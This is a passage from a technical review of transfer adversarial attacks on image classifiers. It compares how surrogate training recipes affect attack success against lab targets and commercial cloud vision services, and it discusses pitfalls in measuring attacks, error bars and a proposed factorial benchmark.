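where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $B$ the batch size and $\mu$ the momentum. Less noise tends to leave the network in a sharper region of the loss. Lowering the learning rate protected the target against transfer attacks and made it less smooth, so by the same reasoning a larger batch or less momentum should also protect it.

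In a query attack, the attacker sends the target many slightly different images and uses its outputs to improve the perturbation. Zimmer and Karame found that a higher learning rate improved robustness to query attacks by up to 28% but reduced robustness to transfer attacks. A defender who lowers the learning rate to resist transfer attacks may therefore make query attacks easier.

These findings also make it harder to compare architectures. Benchmarks usually take their target models from public libraries, where each network was trained with its own settings, so part of the apparent effect of architecture could come from those settings.

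### Commercial services

Someone attacking a commercial image-recognition service usually knows neither the model's architecture nor how it was trained. In *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, Mao and colleagues (2022) attacked major cloud services and found that neither adversarial training nor data augmentation of the surrogate was strongly linked to transfer. No surrogate architecture was consistently best. This study led Zhang and colleagues to ask whether anything better than trial and error was possible.

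Zhang and colleagues used the earlier study's code to send adversarial examples from their ImageNette surrogates to three services. These are the untargeted success rates at 16/255, in percent:

| Surrogate | AWS Rekognition | Baidu Cloud | Alibaba Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 13.4 | 53.8 | 52.2 |
| CutMix | 10.8 | 35.0 | 29.2 |
| Mixup | 10.8 | 39.6 | 33.8 |
| Label smoothing | 12.0 | 43.0 | 33.6 |
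| Cutout | 13.0 | 48.4 | 51.8 |
| Adversarial training, budget 1 | 24.0 | 60.4 | 82.6 |
| Adversarial training, budget 5 | 16.0 | 53.4 | 60.0 |
| IR | 23.6 | 60.0 | 86.0 |
| JR | 22.6 | 60.6 | 79.6 |
| SAM | 16.4 | 59.2 | 68.2 |
| SAM+IR | 28.4 | 63.8 | 93.4 |
| SAM+JR | 16.2 | 61.2 | 79.0 |

On Alibaba Cloud, success depended heavily on how the surrogate was trained, ranging from 29.2% for CutMix to 93.4% for SAM+IR. CutMix and Mixup also clearly reduced success on Baidu Cloud. SAM+IR was the best surrogate on all three services, but it raised success over standard training by only 15 percentage points on AWS and 10 on Baidu Cloud.

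Several differences between the two studies could explain why they disagree:

- **The service and the budget.** On AWS at 8/255, every surrogate had a success rate between 7.8% and 11.4%. All the reported rates are multiples of 0.2, which suggests 500 images per test and a standard error of about 1.3 points at this level. Most of these differences could be noise, so a study under similar conditions would also have found no clear effect.
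- **Broad categories.** On Alibaba Cloud, a training budget of 1 raised success by 30 points and a budget of 5 by only 8. At 8/255, the larger budget lowered it by 3. Cutout made almost no difference, while CutMix cost 23 points. A single label such as "adversarial training" or "data augmentation" can hide these effects.
- **What else varied.** Mao and colleagues also varied the surrogate's architecture and complexity and the attack algorithm. The effect of training then has to stand out against all that variation. Zhang and colleagues kept the surrogate architecture and the attack fixed, which makes the effect of training much easier to see.
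- **Time.** The services may have changed their models between the two studies.

Nobody has tested these explanations against each other. The results on Alibaba Cloud are large enough to show that training can matter a great deal against a real service, but they don't refute the broader claim that surrogate choices interact unpredictably. In the laboratory, SAM+JR never did worse than JR alone in 48 comparisons. But on AWS it did worse, at 16.2% compared with 22.6%, and on Baidu Cloud and Alibaba Cloud it was within one percentage point of JR.

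The AWS results are also the hardest to interpret. With the standard surrogate at 8/255, targeted attacks succeeded 23.0% of the time and untargeted attacks 9.4%, although targeted attacks are normally much harder. Doubling the perturbation budget raised the targeted rate by less than one percentage point. AWS returns its own labels rather than ImageNette's ten classes, so the researchers have to decide which labels count as a match. Many of the targeted successes recorded on AWS may therefore come from loose matching, and some might have occurred even with the original images.

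## How the rules of measurement change the result

The doubtful label matching on AWS is an extreme case of a common problem. Researchers who design laboratory benchmarks also have to decide how long to run an attack, which images to count and what qualifies as a success. These decisions can change a score as much as a better training recipe does.

### Perturbation limits and attack steps

Two perturbation limits can appear equally strict with one surrogate and very different with another. In TA-Bench, the basic attack on an untreated ResNet-50 left the targets at 87.8% accuracy when each colour value could change by up to 8/255, and at 88.2% when the perturbation's total length could not exceed 5. With the slightly adversarially trained surrogate, Li and colleagues measured 47.5% under the first limit and 67.2% under the second. The gain from slight adversarial training is therefore 40 points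 under the first limit and 21 under the second, while the gain from LGV is nearly the same under both.

A perturbation budget can also be too large to show differences between the recipes. At 16/255 on CIFAR-10, IR, SAM, SAM+IR and SAM+JR each fooled Zhang and colleagues' DenseNet121 target at least 99.9% of the time. At 4/255, their success rates ranged from 63.7% to 91.5%.

More attack steps make it easier to fool the surrogate, but not necessarily the target. The table shows success rates in percent from the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, at 16/255. The last column averages their results for the seven ordinarily trained targets.

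| Attack | Steps | ResNet-50 surrogate | Seven targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 49.2 | 28.5 |
| I-FGSM | 10 | 99.6 | 19.6 |
| Momentum | 10 | 99.9 | 34.3 |

FGSM's single large step fooled the surrogate only half the time, yet it transferred better than ten small steps. This may be partly because its perturbation is larger. FGSM moves almost every colour value by the full budget, while small steps in opposite directions partly cancel.

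A short attack may also favour techniques that converge faster. Nesterov momentum beat ordinary momentum by 1.7 points with ten steps in Wang and colleagues' benchmark, but the two were within 0.2 points of each other with 100 steps in TA-Bench. The benchmarks also differ in budget and targets, so this comparison is only suggestive.

Step counts also affect comparisons between targeted and untargeted attacks. In the 2026 benchmark, L2T's targeted success rate was about 20 percentage points lower than its untargeted rate, even though the targeted attack had 30 times as many steps. The gap would probably be larger with equal computation.

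### Which images and errors count

TA-Bench and Gubri et al. keep only images that all their target models classify correctly. Wang et al.'s formula calculates the share of all adversarial examples that the target misclassifies, so if the test set includes images that the target misclassifies even without an attack, those mistakes count as successful attacks.

The adversarially trained target probably misclassifies about 39% of the images without any attack, and the attack success rates seem to include these errors. The rate was 39.7% under plain I-FGSM and 40.6% with momentum, and other weak attacks also came out near 40%. Most targeted attacks succeeded against it less than 1% of the time.

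If $c$ is this clean error rate and $s$ the reported success rate, the success rate on images that the target originally classified correctly is about

$$\frac{s-c}{1-c},$$

assuming that the attack doesn't accidentally correct any mistakes. With $c=0.39$, momentum falls from 40.6% to about 3%, and DRA from 70.8% to about 52%. DRA's lead grows from 30 points to almost 50. The order of the attacks on this one target stays the same, but the uncorrected scores give the target too little weight in an average over all targets.

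Keeping only correctly classified images avoids this, but the remaining images are easy for every target to classify, so they may also be harder to attack than a typical image.

Zhang and colleagues' stricter definition of success lowers the scores of inaccurate surrogates. If every image stayed in the denominator, the adversarially trained surrogates in *Defense That Attacks* could not score above their clean accuracy of 59% to 65%, however well their examples fooled the targets.

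### Preparing the image for the target

A deployed classifier usually resizes or crops an image before classifying it. Li and colleagues found that many earlier evaluations skipped this step or only resized the image to the target model's input size. TA-Bench uses each target's own pre-processing. For ResNet-50, this means enlarging the adversarial image to 256 × 256 pixels and keeping the central 224 × 224, which discards about 23% of its area.

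With I-FGSM and a ResNet-50 surrogate, average target accuracy was 86.2% without pre-processing and 87.8% with it. This 1.6-point difference means that about 12% of the successful attacks stopped working. Li and colleagues saw similar effects with other surrogates and attacks. Attacks that already use random resizing should lose less effectiveness, so leaving out pre-processing could also bias comparisons between attacks, though nobody has reported testing this.

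Wang and colleagues add that several studies test images with fractional colour values, which an ordinary image file cannot store. They recommend saving every adversarial example as a PNG or JPG before testing it. Saving as PNG only rounds the values. This makes no difference with TA-Bench's steps of 1/255, which keep whole values whole, but it can change images made with Gubri and colleagues' steps of 0.4/255. The rounding error is at most 0.5/255, an eighth of their 4/255 budget. JPG compression also removes fine detail, so it could weaken an attack more.

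### Baselines with the same computation

Some attacks compute many gradients at every step, and any attack might improve by doing the same. Li and colleagues tested this for variance tuning, the interaction-reduced attack and TAIG. The interaction-reduced attack (unrelated to the IR penalty) is designed to weaken interactions between parts of the perturbation. TAIG uses integrated gradients, a method for attributing a prediction to individual pixels.

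For each attack, the researchers built a baseline that makes the same kind of random changes to the image, computes the same number of gradients and averages them. All three baselines transferred better than the published attacks under both perturbation limits. The random changes and the averaging therefore seem to account for most of the transfer, and the more elaborate ideas add little or nothing.

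The formula for variance tuning makes this result less surprising. As Wang and colleagues write it, the correction is the average gradient over nearby images $x'$ minus the gradient at the image itself:

$$V(x)=\mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[\nabla L(x')\big]-\nabla L(x).$$

The attack then adds $V(x)$ to $\nabla L(x)$. If both terms are computed on the same image, $\nabla L(x)$ cancels, leaving only the average gradient over nearby images, which is the baseline.

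Comparing new attacks with weak baselines also hides a lack of progress. Of the 21 gradient-based attacks that Wang and colleagues list after variance tuning, ten scored lower than variance tuning, and three scored lower than even plain momentum. Seven of the 15 input transformation attacks listed after DEM, which averages gradients over several resized copies, scored lower than DEM. The researchers blame unfair comparisons in the original papers, some of which tested a new input transformation only against gradient-based attacks.

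A method that scores lower than variance tuning has not always failed, because variance tuning uses many more gradients. IE-FGSM, for example, scored 43.1% compared with 52.7% for variance tuning, but it averages only two gradients per step.

Comparisons of surrogate training also need baselines that use the same amount of compute. An attacker could train two ordinary surrogates with the compute needed for one SAM surrogate, or four to eight with the compute needed for slight adversarial training, and attack them together as an ensemble. Gubri and colleagues' comparison of training recipes includes no such ensemble.

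A benchmark should state exactly which weights it uses, even for an ordinary surrogate. Wang and colleagues point out that the newer ResNet weights in torchvision, a widely used model library, come from training with stronger data augmentation. They recommend these weights for reliable evaluation, but the weights could be a poor baseline for a surrogate.

### Tuning without the test targets

An attacker cannot try 150 stopping epochs on the target and keep the best one. Gubri and colleagues note that tuning a recipe on specific targets would amount to a query attack, which their attacker cannot carry out.

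Picking the recipe with the highest score makes results look better by chance. If ten equally good recipes have independent sampling errors of 1.6 points, the highest score will be about 2.4 points too high on average.

Gubri and colleagues reduce both problems by tuning on different target models from those used for testing. They also used separate images for tuning. To tune SAM's radius on CIFAR-10, they used separate surrogates as well, then trained three new ones for the main results. Both sets of targets still include VGG models, with VGG11 and VGG16 used for tuning and VGG13 and VGG19 for testing. The results are therefore stronger evidence about transfer to new models of familiar types than to unfamiliar types.

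TA-Bench uses separate images for tuning and evaluation, but Li and colleagues tuned the attack techniques against the same ten models that served as targets in the main comparison. They also seem to have selected the strong attack using the same results they report for it, because the search and the main comparison give the same average accuracy, 42.42%. Selecting it this way can't explain much of its advantage, since the ten best combinations in the search were within a point of one another and the winner beat the basic attack by 49 points.

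The 15 additional targets are a better test because they were not used for tuning. Most conclusions held, but the best attack changed. In the main comparison, self-ensemble on DeiT-B came first, with 18.6% target accuracy, and LinBP, which simplifies backpropagation, had 18.8% with a ConvNeXt-B surrogate. On the new targets, accuracy was 36.4% under self-ensemble and 30.8% under LinBP. The change of targets is a more likely reason for this switch than leakage from tuning. Leakage should have favoured LinBP in the main comparison, because Li and colleagues tuned LinBP on the main models and used published settings for self-ensemble.

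### More images or more surrogates

If an attack fools a target on half of 1,000 images, the standard error from the choice of images is $\sqrt{0.5\times0.5/1000}$, or 1.6 percentage points.

Retraining the surrogate can change the result far more, as the error bar of 16.4 points for IR against MobileNetV2 on ImageNette at 8/255 suggests. The captions of Zhang and colleagues' results tables do not define the bars, but each bar is probably the distance from the average to the furthest of the three runs. A single run on 500 images can only produce multiples of 0.2, and in the untargeted ImageNette results, both adding the bar to the average and subtracting it always give a multiple of 0.2.

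If so, the standard deviation between these IR surrogates is between 14.2 and 16.4 points. With $k$ surrogates, $n$ images, a standard deviation of $\sigma$ between surrogates and a success rate of $p$, the standard error of the average is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{k}+\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

For $\sigma=14.2$ points and $p=0.5$, this gives:

| Surrogates | Images | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
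| 1 | 1,000 | 14.3 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 14.2 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 8.3 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 4.8 |

Ten times as many images make almost no difference here, while two more surrogates cut the error by over 40%.

This is not true of every recipe. The SAM surrogates had an error bar of 1.1 points in the same test, less than the spread of about 2.2 points that comes from the choice of 500 images. IR was stable on CIFAR-10 at this budget, with error bars of at most 0.6 points. A benchmark therefore has to measure the spread for each recipe and dataset.

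Error bars from different papers are not directly comparable. Gubri and colleagues usually show two standard deviations on either side of the average, but only one in their plots of SAM's radius. They also sample new images for each CIFAR-10 run, so their bars include some of the error from sampling images. With three runs, a 95% confidence interval for the average extends about 2.5 standard deviations on either side. Gubri and colleagues' usual bars come close to that, while Zhang and colleagues' bars, as interpreted above, cover little more than one standard deviation.

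For the IR surrogates, a 95% interval would extend at least 35 points on either side of the average. IR's 23-point lead over SAM against MobileNetV2 could therefore be due to chance.

### The effect of initial weights

In *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, Katzir and Elovici (2021) isolated one source of this randomness. They trained 102 VGG19 networks on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their random initial weights, then used two as surrogates and 100 as targets. For each of 100 images, they made 100 adversarial versions from each surrogate, with matching attack settings.

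In untargeted attacks, the two surrogates gave the same outcome 80% of the time, largely because many examples fooled no target. Without those examples, agreement was 27% for untargeted attacks and 14% for targeted ones. Katzir and Elovici conclude that even an attacker who knows the target's architecture and training data cannot predict whether a particular adversarial example will transfer. They argue that transfer attacks are therefore of little use to someone who cannot risk a failed attempt.

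These figures are weaker evidence about average success rates, because two surrogates can succeed equally often but on different images. The attack was also unusual because it looks for images just across the surrogate's decision boundary, where small differences between networks should matter most. PGD can push an image further past the boundary, so its results may depend less on the initial weights.

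The experiment also shows why making many adversarial versions of a few images is no substitute for using more images. For each example, the researchers measured the share of the 100 targets it fooled. In the untargeted CIFAR-10 test with one surrogate, this share had a standard deviation of 0.19 among versions of the same image, compared with 0.45 across all examples. Some images were easy to attack and others hard, so results for versions of the same image are far from independent.

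### A benchmark that would meet these points

*Towards Good Practices in Evaluating Transfer Adversarial Attacks*, published by Zhao and colleagues in 2022, recommends comparing a technique with others of the same category. Gubri and colleagues follow this recommendation by comparing SAM with other training recipes before testing how well it combines with attack techniques. Li and colleagues note that Zhao and colleagues also draw attention to how visible the perturbations are, which a limit on each colour value controls only roughly.

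To measure how training choices combine, a benchmark should also be factorial, meaning that it trains surrogates with every combination of the choices it studies. One possible design is:

| Part | Specification |
|---|---|
| SAM | None, radius 0.05 or radius 0.3 |
| Input penalty | None, IR or JR |
| Slight adversarial training | No or yes |
| Mixup | No or yes |
| Surrogates | Five seeds per recipe, for a ResNet and a vision transformer, on CIFAR-10 and an ImageNet subset |
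| Targets | Per dataset, 10 for tuning and 20 others for testing, with varied architectures and training |
| Attacks | A basic and a strong attack, with 10 and 100 steps, at 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255 |
| Images | At least 1,000 that played no part in tuning, saved as files and passed through each target's pre-processing |
| Results | Accuracy before and after the attack for every target and seed, with the computation used |

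The first four rows give 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 36 recipes. Training each with five seeds on two architectures and two datasets takes 720 runs. Tuning IR, JR, slight adversarial training and Mixup at five strengths each, with two seeds, adds 160 runs, and the targets add 60, for a total of about 940. Early stopping and weight averaging need no extra runs if the researchers save the weights during training.

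Five seeds are enough for most questions because every surrogate contributes to every estimate. For one architecture and dataset, the average effect of slight adversarial training comes from comparing 90 surrogates with 90 others. If results vary by 5 points across seeds, the standard error is about 0.7 points for this effect and about 1.5 points for its interaction with Mixup.

The design would also test pairs that the existing studies left out, such as JR with large-radius SAM. A first version with only a ResNet on CIFAR-10 would take about 250 runs.
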